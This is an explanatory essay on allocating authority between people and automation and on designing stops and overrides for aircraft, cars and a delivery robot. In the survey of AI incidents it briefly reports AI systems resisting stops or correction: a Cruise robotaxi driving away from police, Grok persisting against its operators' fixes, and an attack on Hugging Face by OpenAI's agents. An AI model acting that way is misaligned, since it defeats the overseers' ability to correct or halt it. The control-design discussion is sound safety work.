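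If the alert sounds at 40 metres per second, the hesitation does no harm because enough runway remains to stop. If it sounds at 74, the aircraft reaches 78 before the stop begins and runs off the end of the runway at 34. We assume that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm at the lower alert speed and 5 at the higher one, and that the overrun does 100.

| Speed at the alert | Expected harm if the computer stops at once | Expected harm if the pilot decides |
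|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| 74 m/s | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 |

The pilot is the better choice at 40 metres per second, but at 74 the computer does a small fraction of the harm that the pilot does. At the higher speed, the computer would remain the better choice until two thirds of its alerts were false. Pilots may hesitate more often than the one time in ten assumed here, because delays that long were more common in the Qantas simulator study.

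The example assumes that a pilot who hesitates past V1 still stops. Continuing the takeoff would usually do far less harm, and training pilots to continue would narrow the gap. The computer in the example also reacts only to engine failures, so it would have missed the jammed elevator at Ypsilanti.

Inagaki also considered keeping the pilot in charge at every speed and improving the display. The pilot has only a second or two to interpret an "engine failure" message, which means "stop" if it appears before V1 and "continue" if it appears after. A display could show "Abort" or "Go" instead. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between the pilot and the computer did.

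### Warning, acting and blocking

Inagaki and Sheridan extended the analysis to cars. In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't respond. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. To do either, it has to detect the danger and detect that the driver isn't braking. If these two checks fail independently, the chances of preventing a crash are

with a warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds in time)

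with automatic braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

Automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning, because it doesn't depend on the driver responding in time. Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. A warning then prevents about 66% of crashes, and automatic braking prevents about 94%.

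The comparison also has to include false alarms. Suppose that for every real emergency, the computer checks 1,000 safe situations and misjudges one. Automatic braking then prevents 0.28 more crashes per emergency than a warning does, but also causes about one needless emergency stop. Automatic braking is worthwhile if a needless stop does less than about 28% as much harm as a crash. Needless stops probably meet this condition on most roads, though a car following too closely may hit the one that brakes.

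Waiting longer lets the computer collect more information and make fewer false judgements. But it also leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning, so the case for letting a system act by itself is stronger when it needs to wait.

In the second case, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching in the next lane. The computer can sound a warning or resist the steering. With *hard protection*, it ignores the driver's input for a while. With *soft protection*, it stiffens the wheel, but the driver can still change lanes by turning harder. Hard protection prevents the most crashes when the computer is right, but when the computer is wrong, it stops the driver from making a safe lane change. The computer is also more likely to misjudge the driver here, because it has to infer what they are about to do from signs such as glances in the mirror.

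In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but resist one that prevents what they want to do. The computer in those experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might be less tolerant of both kinds of intervention on real roads. The researchers conclude that machines sometimes need to take authority without waiting for a person, and suggest letting the person take it back when necessary.

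### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Some fighter aircraft already take control from their pilots in an emergency. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

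The system waits until the last moment. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. With its wings level, it would lose about 140 metres more during a five-g pull to level flight. The system can therefore start the pull about 1.4 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground, plus time to roll upright and a margin for error, which is too late to ask a person for approval.

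Acting this late also limits unwanted activations. A pilot who is deliberately flying low will normally have pulled up by then, and one who hasn't may have fainted, lost track of the aircraft's height or become fixed on a target. If the system acted three seconds earlier in the example, it would take control 300 metres higher and interrupt many intentional dives. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision.

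Pilots can override the automatic pull-up or add to it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot with an Arizona training squadron who fainted during a hard turn or similar high-speed manoeuvre. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and the student woke and pulled harder.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The count is undated and may be out of date, since the same page describes plans for 2019 and 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory, another of the developers, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in this type of accident. Neither organization gives a number of needless pull-ups to compare with the lives saved.

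The argument for machine authority is unusually strong for automatic ground-collision avoidance. An unconscious pilot can't act or use any knowledge of the situation. The terrain doesn't move, a pilot hardly ever has a good reason to hit it, and a needless pull-up normally does much less harm than a crash. None of these conditions holds for a system that has to tell an enemy missile from a friendly jet.

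More air forces are adopting the system. The US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

### Airbus and Boeing

*Flight-envelope protection* keeps an aircraft within limits such as a safe speed, bank angle and load on the wings. On modern Airbus airliners, the pilot cannot exceed most of these limits in normal operation. Even if the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, the computers will prevent a stall or an excessive load. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by using more force.

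A hard limit helps a pilot who has to react at once. Near a mountain, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. A soft limit is better when exceeding it is the lesser danger. Airliners have to withstand 50% more than the greatest load expected in service, so a Boeing pilot can use some of that margin to avoid a collision, at the risk of damaging the aircraft.

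Hard protection also depends more on accurate sensors. On October 7, 2008, false data about the angle of the airflow caused a Qantas Airbus A330's computers to pitch the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Soft protection depends more on the pilot, who may override a limit by mistake. Overall accident rates can't show which approach is safer, because the two manufacturers' aircraft also differ in many other ways, including age, pilot training and design.

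### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop, and the taxi did. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past with the stop arms still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

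Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so human drivers on the scene did no better than the remote worker. The month before, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after earlier incidents with school buses. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

The worker's answer replaced the car's correct decision with a wrong one, as an override can, though it wasn't strictly an override because the car had asked for it. Humans can judge wrongly even when they have time. The car had already stopped and could have waited, so there was no emergency to justify giving either side authority for the sake of speed.

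The incident also tests the companies' assurance that their cars reject unsafe advice. Zoox told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said more cautiously that its system "can also reject" suggestions. Markey's office asked whether the worker held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. The worker was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is a less likely explanation, but the picture may still have been delayed.

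A car is least able to reject bad advice when it asks because it is unsure. Suppose its own sensors put the chance that the bus's signals are active at 80%, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

The car would have good reason to believe the worker, but that wouldn't be enough to justify driving on. If passing a bus that is loading children does 100 times as much expected harm as waiting, the car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is loading children exceeds 1%.

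One solution is to let either the software or the remote worker keep the car stationary, but require both to agree before it moves. In Austin, the car would have stayed stopped after the "No" unless the software had also determined with confidence that the signals were inactive. More cars would stay stuck under this rule, as they did in San Francisco's blackout. The rule also suits only situations in which wrongly waiting is less dangerous than wrongly moving, so it would not suit a car stopped on a railway crossing.

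### What the law requires

Laws have often assumed that a person must be in charge. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if the human must always be in control, automatic braking isn't allowed.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The organization using the system chooses the overseer and must itself suspend use in some circumstances. Perez notes that no public authority has the power to use the stop.

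An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If an overseer presses stop when halting would be dangerous, the words "safe state" in the stop requirement could justify a short delay, but the requirement doesn't specify how long the machine may take or who decides.

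Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it runs: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, unless the operator has good cause to refuse. The Vietnamese law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension or recall. None of the forty documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

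The survey covers instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, and it isn't exhaustive. It leaves out vehicle codes and other rules for existing activities that now use AI. Many time-critical systems fall under such rules, including the UN regulation that specifies how an automated car must stop, so the law on stopping cars is more developed than the count of seven suggests.

Lawmakers have occasionally considered the harm that shutting down an AI system can do. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers of large AI models to be able to shut them down fully, and to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

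### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Authority matters only if someone can use it. Perez studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, to find out how often people or institutions stop harmful AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident under rules written beforehand. Perez settled the models' disagreements by a fixed procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

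No stop occurred in 972 of these, or 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Companies, courts, regulators and service providers accounted for 209 of the 241 stops, and technical cutoffs inside the system for only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had created the means or the authority to make it:

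| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

Agentic systems, such as self-driving cars, pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. When harm came from one of these systems, or was physical, a legal right to stop the system would usually have achieved little without new technology. For most other harms, such as those from deepfakes or biased scoring, the study suggests that legal powers were lacking.

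That division depends partly on a coding rule. The study treated harmful content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, even though it recorded that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

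The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stops fail in general, because a database of harms will miss many systems that people stopped before they caused harm. Stops were more common among agentic systems (32%) than non-agentic ones (18%), but the degree of autonomy was among the least reliable classifications.

Open resistance to a stop was extremely rare in the records, and Perez found only two cases. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The database snapshot dates from May 2026, so it does not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July.

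## How to build an override that does not cause failures

Designers who add one of the missing stops that Perez counted also have to make sure that using it does no harm.

Consider a robot that carries parcels along city pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second. It steers itself and crosses roads at marked crossings. A remote operator watches several of these robots by video and can stop, redirect or drive any of them. Anyone nearby can press a red button on the robot's lid.

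### Finding unsafe overrides in advance

A method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks for harmful commands while the machine is still a design. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Older methods mostly look for parts that break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended. Analysts map who controls what, list each command and ask how it could lead to harm. The handbook gives four ways, which apply to the robot's stop command as follows:

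| How the stop can be unsafe | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The robot rolls towards some steps while the operator is busy with another robot | A controller on board that brakes by itself |
| Someone gives it and it does harm | The robot stops on a tram track | A stop that depends on where the robot is |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A "stop" arrives after the "go" that was meant to follow it | Numbered commands that expire |
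| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot moves off with a child still in front of it, or blocks a ramp overnight | Conditions for resuming |

Each entry in the analysis has five parts: who gives the command, which of the four kinds it is, the command itself, the situation and the hazard. One entry for the robot would be that the remote operator gives the stop command while the robot is on a tram track, so a tram may hit it. The handbook's example is an automatic brake that comes on during a normal take-off and could slow the aircraft after V1.

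The entry has to describe the true situation, not what the operator believes. An operator watching video that is three seconds old might press stop thinking the robot is still on the pavement. Analysts look for causes like this video delay in the next step. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which uses STPA on a medical robot, lists the usual causes for human operators: missing or late feedback, a wrong idea of how the machine behaves, and faulty instructions.

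The handbook calls the four kinds provably complete, but nobody can prove that the list of situations is, and a team that never thinks of tram tracks will miss the second entry. STPA also assumes the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so designers still have to compare probabilities and harms to decide what to fix first.

### Transferring control without a jolt

A change of controller can make a machine lurch even when both controllers work properly. Many controllers set a motor's power by adding two numbers. One is proportional to the current error, and the other is a stored value that builds up for as long as an error lasts:

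power = *P* × error + stored value

Suppose the robot is climbing a ramp at 1 metre per second with its motor at 40% power. The operator takes over and asks for 1.2 metres per second, so the error is 0.2. If *P* is 50, the first term is 10%. The operator's controller has just started, so its stored value is zero. Power drops from 40% to 10%, and the robot slows down although the operator asked it to speed up.

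To prevent the jump, the new controller should start with

stored value = current power − *P* × error

which is 40 − 10 = 30%. The motor then stays at 40% at the moment of the switch. If the stored value grows by 20 times the error each second, power starts to rise by 4 percentage points a second.

The opposite problem occurs when an inactive controller keeps adding up errors. With an error of 0.5 for one minute, its stored value would reach 600%, and the robot would suddenly move forward at full power when the operator took over. The inactive controller should therefore keep matching its output to the active controller's.

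A smooth transfer also preserves the previous controller's errors. At Nagoya the pilots inherited the autopilot's nose-up trim. The person taking over needs to see the inherited setting, such as "motor at 40%". An emergency stop shouldn't preserve the previous command, because its purpose is to change that command abruptly.

### Sharing the steering

In haptic shared control, a person and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel or joystick, so each can respond to the other. This could prevent a conflict from building up unnoticed. A driver who feels the wheel turning the wrong way can resist it immediately, without first taking over. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue that people should interact with automation continuously and keep final authority.

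*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared this with *traded control*, in which the automation gives up control once the driver turns the wheel hard enough. Twenty-four drivers in a simulator overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

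Drivers reacted sooner with shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also pushed less hard on the wheel at their strongest and kept a longer minimum time to collision, though the latter differed by only 0.35 standard deviations. Some of the faster reaction may be due to how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they counted a reaction from the moment driver and car pushed against each other. If the driver is already holding the wheel, that can happen as soon as the car turns. The traded control was also a basic version that gave no warnings.

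Shared control did not measurably reduce the average conflict between driver and car. Some drivers complained about forces that opposed what they were trying to do. Drivers felt less understood by the car as conflict increased.

Shared control can also hinder a sharp turn. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested 30 drivers who had to take over at 100 km/h with five or seven seconds' warning. With shared control, they held a steadier line afterwards but passed closer to obstacles. Drivers and automation pushed against each other more when the warning was shorter. The automation planned every lane change to last four seconds, which was probably too slow for drivers who had only five seconds' warning.

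The automation can reduce such conflicts by changing its plan when the driver pushes on the steering wheel. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes a test car that did this. Once the driver had steered it towards another lane, the car followed that lane without the driver having to keep pushing.

Other designs transfer authority gradually. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) describes a design for cars that coordinate their speeds by radio. The design typically gives the driver more authority once they have settled in, within about ten seconds, and it produced smaller swings in speed than an immediate takeover. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) reports better steering and stability when the rate of transfer depends on how well the driver is performing, but only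 in simulations without human drivers.

Mixing two commands can be worse than following either. If a delivery robot's software wants to pass a lamp post on the left and its operator wants to pass on the right, averaging their commands steers the robot into the post. Shared or gradual control therefore suits a handover with time to spare, but in an emergency the person should get full authority immediately.

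### A simple controller that takes over in time

The operator may need several seconds to notice that the robot is heading for a kerb. *Runtime assurance* reduces reliance on the operator by monitoring the machine as it runs and correcting unsafe commands. In one form, the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally drives while a simple, thoroughly checked controller stands by. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

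A monitor selects which controller controls the robot. It allows the complex controller's next command only if the simple controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a wall. The car is already unsafe if it can no longer stop in time, even if it has not hit anything yet.

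At 1.5 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. The monitor has to act earlier than that, because the robot keeps moving between checks and before the brakes take hold. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to add a margin for how much can change in one time step. With a brake delay included, the monitor should switch when

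distance to the kerb ≤ *v*²/2*b* + *v* × (time between checks + brake delay)

where *v* is the speed and *b* the braking rate. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it should switch about 1.6 metres from the kerb.

The monitor can check a person's commands in the same way, as the fighter jets' ground-collision system does. When a student pilot fainted over Arizona in May 2016, the F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. An instructor in another aircraft noticed in time and radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and the instructor could not control the jet. The system took control around the third call.

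*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a Simplex system built for a robot much like the one in the example, which has the same top speed and must stay within a metre of its planned path. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation that followed the researchers' equations exactly. They then used a more realistic simulation to work out how far ahead a real robot has to look.

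Engineers also use runtime assurance in aircraft flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for controllers that learn from data and are too complex to verify completely. The monitor limits what the controller can do, so engineers don't have to prove that the controller will always behave well.

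If the designers underestimate what the simple controller can recover from, the monitor will interrupt the complex one needlessly. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem by providing two simple controllers with different settings and accounting for how sharply the path curved. The monitor also enforces only the limits its designers wrote down, so it wouldn't stop a robot from delivering a parcel to the wrong house. The monitor needs reliable sensors too, which MCAS on the 737 MAX lacked.

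### Commands that expire

A correct command can become dangerous if it arrives late. Suppose the operator sees a gap in the traffic and tells the robot to cross a six-metre road. The robot needs four seconds to cross. If the command arrives three seconds late, the gap may have closed.

Each "go" command should have an expiry time, perhaps one second after the video frame on which the operator based it. If the command arrives later, the robot discards it and tells the operator. Commands should also be numbered in the order they are sent. If "stop" is number 7 and "go" is number 8, a robot that receives 8 first should ignore 7 when it arrives. With several operators, the robot should apply this rule only to commands from the same person, so that one operator's "go" can't cancel another's "stop".

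Expiry times depend on accurate clocks. If the robot's clock is two seconds slow, it will accept commands that are two seconds too old. To avoid this, the robot can put its own time on each video frame, and the operator's console can send that time back with the command. The robot then measures the whole delay with one clock.

A command can also specify the mode in which it applies. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" didn't intend to fire, but the system was in automatic mode. A command to "make ready, if in semi-automatic mode" would have had no effect. But the robot will sometimes reject a useful command because of a trivial mismatch.

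Operators also need to know how old their information is. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people videos from a ground vehicle and from a drone flying ahead of it. The scene may change between the time the drone films a place and the time the vehicle reaches it. Participants were more likely to take over when the two sources disagreed. Andersson and Othman propose displaying the time difference between the two views, but their experiment did not test this.

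*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system in which every permission given to an AI agent has a time limit, and an agent can pass on only a narrower version of its own permissions. An agent that resumes after a long pause therefore can't act on an approval that has since expired. Tallam has tested the core software but not the full system with working agents.

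### Stops and default actions for each situation

One stop response can't suit every place the robot might be. It also needs a default action for when the connection fails or a request gets no answer. The designers might choose these responses:

| Situation | Operator presses stop | Connection fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling along the pavement | Brake and stay there | Move to the edge of the pavement and stop |
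| Waiting at a kerb | Stay there | Stay there, but back away if others need the space |
| Crossing a road | Leave the road, then stop | Leave the road, then stop |
| Touching a person | Brake at once and don't move | Brake at once and don't move |

The last row covers cases like the Cruise taxi, which dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The rule works only if the robot can detect that it is touching someone. If contact is uncertain, the robot should stay still unless it is in the path of traffic, where the designers have to weigh the danger of dragging someone against the danger of a collision.

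An operator who presses stop and sees the robot keep crossing may think the command has failed, so the screen should show "leaving the road, stopping in 3 seconds". A second press shouldn't force an immediate stop, because people press repeatedly when they are alarmed, as riders do on runaway escalators. An immediate stop needs a separate control, which can be the button on the lid, since the person pressing it is beside the robot and can push it out of the road.

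*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers what a remotely driven car should do when it loses its connection. Braking in a straight line can be unsafe on a city street if another vehicle is following, according to earlier simulations by some of the same researchers. The paper also cites a British standard that describes this manoeuvre as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. German rules for remote driving require an automatic manoeuvre but don't specify its design.

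Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system could bring the car to a suitable stop without the connection. The company would then no longer have to prove that the mobile network, which it can't control, will never fail. But the rule could rule out remote driving in places such as roadworks, where self-driving cars most need remote help. The paper illustrates the proposal with a worked example but does not report a road trial.

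Another method is to keep enough clear space ahead for the vehicle to stop. If the delivery robot treats half a second of silence as a lost connection, it travels 0.75 metres before it starts braking and another 1.1 metres while it stops. It should therefore slow down whenever it has less than about 1.9 metres of clear pavement.

Designers should also consider what happens if every robot takes the default action at once. Waiting at the kerb is safe for one robot, but after a network failure thirty of them could block the crossing, much as the waiting Waymo cars did during San Francisco's blackout.

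Tallam offers six alternatives to allowing or blocking an AI agent's action. The system can pause the action, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action's details, postpone it until some condition holds, or reverse it afterwards if possible.

### A separate path for the stop command

If the robot's main computer has to process the stop command, the command won't work when that computer freezes. The Simplex architecture has the same weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects the machine only if the monitor and the simple controller are running correctly.

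The robot could have a small second computer, with its own radio and battery, that controls the power to the motors. The main computer sends it a signal ten times a second, and if three signals in a row fail to arrive, the second computer applies the brakes. When the operator presses stop, the second computer gives the main computer five seconds to finish the manoeuvre, which is enough to clear a six-metre road. If the robot is still moving after that, the second computer cuts the power.

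This arrangement helps only to the extent that the two computers fail independently. Suppose the main computer and the stop path each fail on one day in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one day in a million. If 5% of the main computer's failures also disable the stop path, both fail on about one day in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

Shared software is one cause of such joint failures. *GURU* notes that identical copies of a program contain the same faults, and that the established defence in nuclear plants is to use different designs. The robot's two computers should therefore run different programs, and preferably use different mobile networks.

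A separate stop shouldn't disable the equipment people need to recover. On the 737 MAX, the switches that cut off the automatic trim also cut off the pilots' own electric trim. If cutting the power locks a robot's wheels, bystanders need a lever that unlocks them.

Designers can let several people stop the system directly. The *STPA Handbook* says that this can save time, because nobody has to go through a chain of command, but that each person may assume someone else will act. At Davis station, any rider could have pressed the button, but none did. Each robot should therefore have one operator responsible for watching it, even if many people can stop it.

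### Conditions for starting again

Automation that resumes control too readily can undo the override or work against the person who made it. In experiments by Dehais and colleagues, the robot set off for its base each time the operator let go of the joystick. Under traded control in George and colleagues' simulator, the automation began to take over again once the driver had gone one second without turning the wheel firmly, and some drivers complained of abrupt transitions.

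Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which give control back as soon as the machine is safe again, from *latched* ones, which wait for a specified condition. An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly when the machine is close to a limit. Jäger and colleagues avoid this by returning control only once the robot is well within the safe region. A robot that intervenes when it is 80 centimetres from its path might give control back at 30 centimetres.

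This kind of automatic return is reasonable after the robot has corrected its own steering. After a person has stopped it, the stop should last until a person releases it, because they may have seen something that the robot's sensors missed. Before moving, the robot should

- check its surroundings again and discard its old route
- confirm that no other stop is still in force
- show the operator what it will do next
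- preset its controllers so that it doesn't lurch.

These checks take time, and a stopped robot may be in somebody's way. If its operator has gone off duty, another operator must be able to see a note of why it stopped and release it. After a fleet-wide stop, the company should restart the robots in small groups, for much the same reason that exchanges reopen with an auction after a halt.

### Testing overrides in mid-action

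Testing the stop button while the robot is parked shows little except that the button is connected. Testers also need to press it during each phase of a trip and during the transitions between phases. They should delay messages, deliver them out of order and give several overrides in a row. Boeing's simulator tests left out repeated activations of MCAS.

Pressing stop at random times is a poor way to find brief faults. Suppose the robot mishandles a stop only during the half-second when it leaves the kerb, once in a 20-minute trip. A randomly timed test has a one in 2,400 chance of hitting that half-second, so there is about a two in three chance that 1,000 such tests would all miss the fault. A test that triggers the stop as the front wheels leave the kerb would find it on the first attempt.

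For every override, the robot and the operator's console should record when the hazard became visible, when the operator pressed stop, when the command arrived, when the robot began to respond and when it reached a safe state. The first of these times usually has to come from someone reviewing the video afterwards. The records should also include the robot's mode, the video the operator saw and any command the robot rejected. Tallam recommends records that reveal any later alteration. A field for who was in control would also help, since Tesla's crash reports showed how easily the data can omit remote driving.

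As with takeover times, an average doesn't show how slow the slowest cases are. Suppose 95 of 100 stops take half a second and five take eight seconds. The average is just under 0.9 seconds, well within a two-second window, but the five slow stops come too late. Jäger and colleagues report both the average time for their monitor, 0.028 milliseconds, and the worst, 4.13 milliseconds. The worst is almost 150 times as long as the average but still less than a tenth of the time available.

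A useful report gives the median time for a stop to take effect, the time within which 99% of stops took effect, the slowest case and the share that missed the window. It should count commands that never took effect as failures instead of leaving them out, as many takeover studies did with drivers who failed to respond. The number of tests also matters, because even after 300 successful tests in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

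Operators need practice too, including with cases where the right decision is to leave the robot alone. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles, and cites one on monitoring ships remotely for the finding that skilled operators are better at avoiding unnecessary interventions, although this doesn't show that they learned to do so from drills. Another article in the review suggests that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a different task before taking over a vehicle. Drills should therefore begin without warning while the operator is busy, because an announced drill mostly measures how fast people are when they already expect trouble.

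### Accidents, attacks and complexity

Every added override can be triggered by mistake, or for fun by children pressing the button on the robot's lid. Designers could add a confirmation step, but that would slow down someone whose coat is caught in a wheel. Making unneeded stops less harmful is usually better. On the pavement, an unneeded stop delays a parcel by a few minutes. Confirmation makes more sense for commands that are rarely urgent and affect many machines, such as recalling the whole fleet for maintenance.

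Attackers can also misuse overrides, which was the main objection to putting abort devices on nuclear missiles. Someone who broke into the delivery company's network could stop every robot in the city, or drive one into traffic. If each command has a number and an expiry time, robots can reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again later. The company can also separate permissions so that the emergency channel can only stop robots. Someone who stole that channel's codes could then cause a nuisance but couldn't steer a robot.

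Strict security could block a genuine stop, for example if a password has expired. The button on each robot's lid should work without a password, since an attacker would have to visit the robots one at a time. For remote stops, the company has to decide what a robot should do when a command fails its security check. Accepting unverified stops would let anyone halt the fleet, so a sensible compromise is to slow the robot down and alert a second operator.

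The hardest of these objections to answer is that overrides add complexity. In the 1980s, NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system. Every software problem came from the program that managed the backup, not from the simpler control software. Each new override can also interact with existing ones. Three overrides make three pairs to test, and six make 15, before counting the robot's modes.

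Designers should therefore add an override only if it covers a failure that the other overrides don't. The robot's lid button works when the network is down, and the second computer works when the main one has frozen. A stop button in the customer's phone app would need the same network as the operator's, and customers would mostly press it when they couldn't see the robot. The company would do better to leave it out unless testing showed that it prevented accidents that the other overrides didn't.
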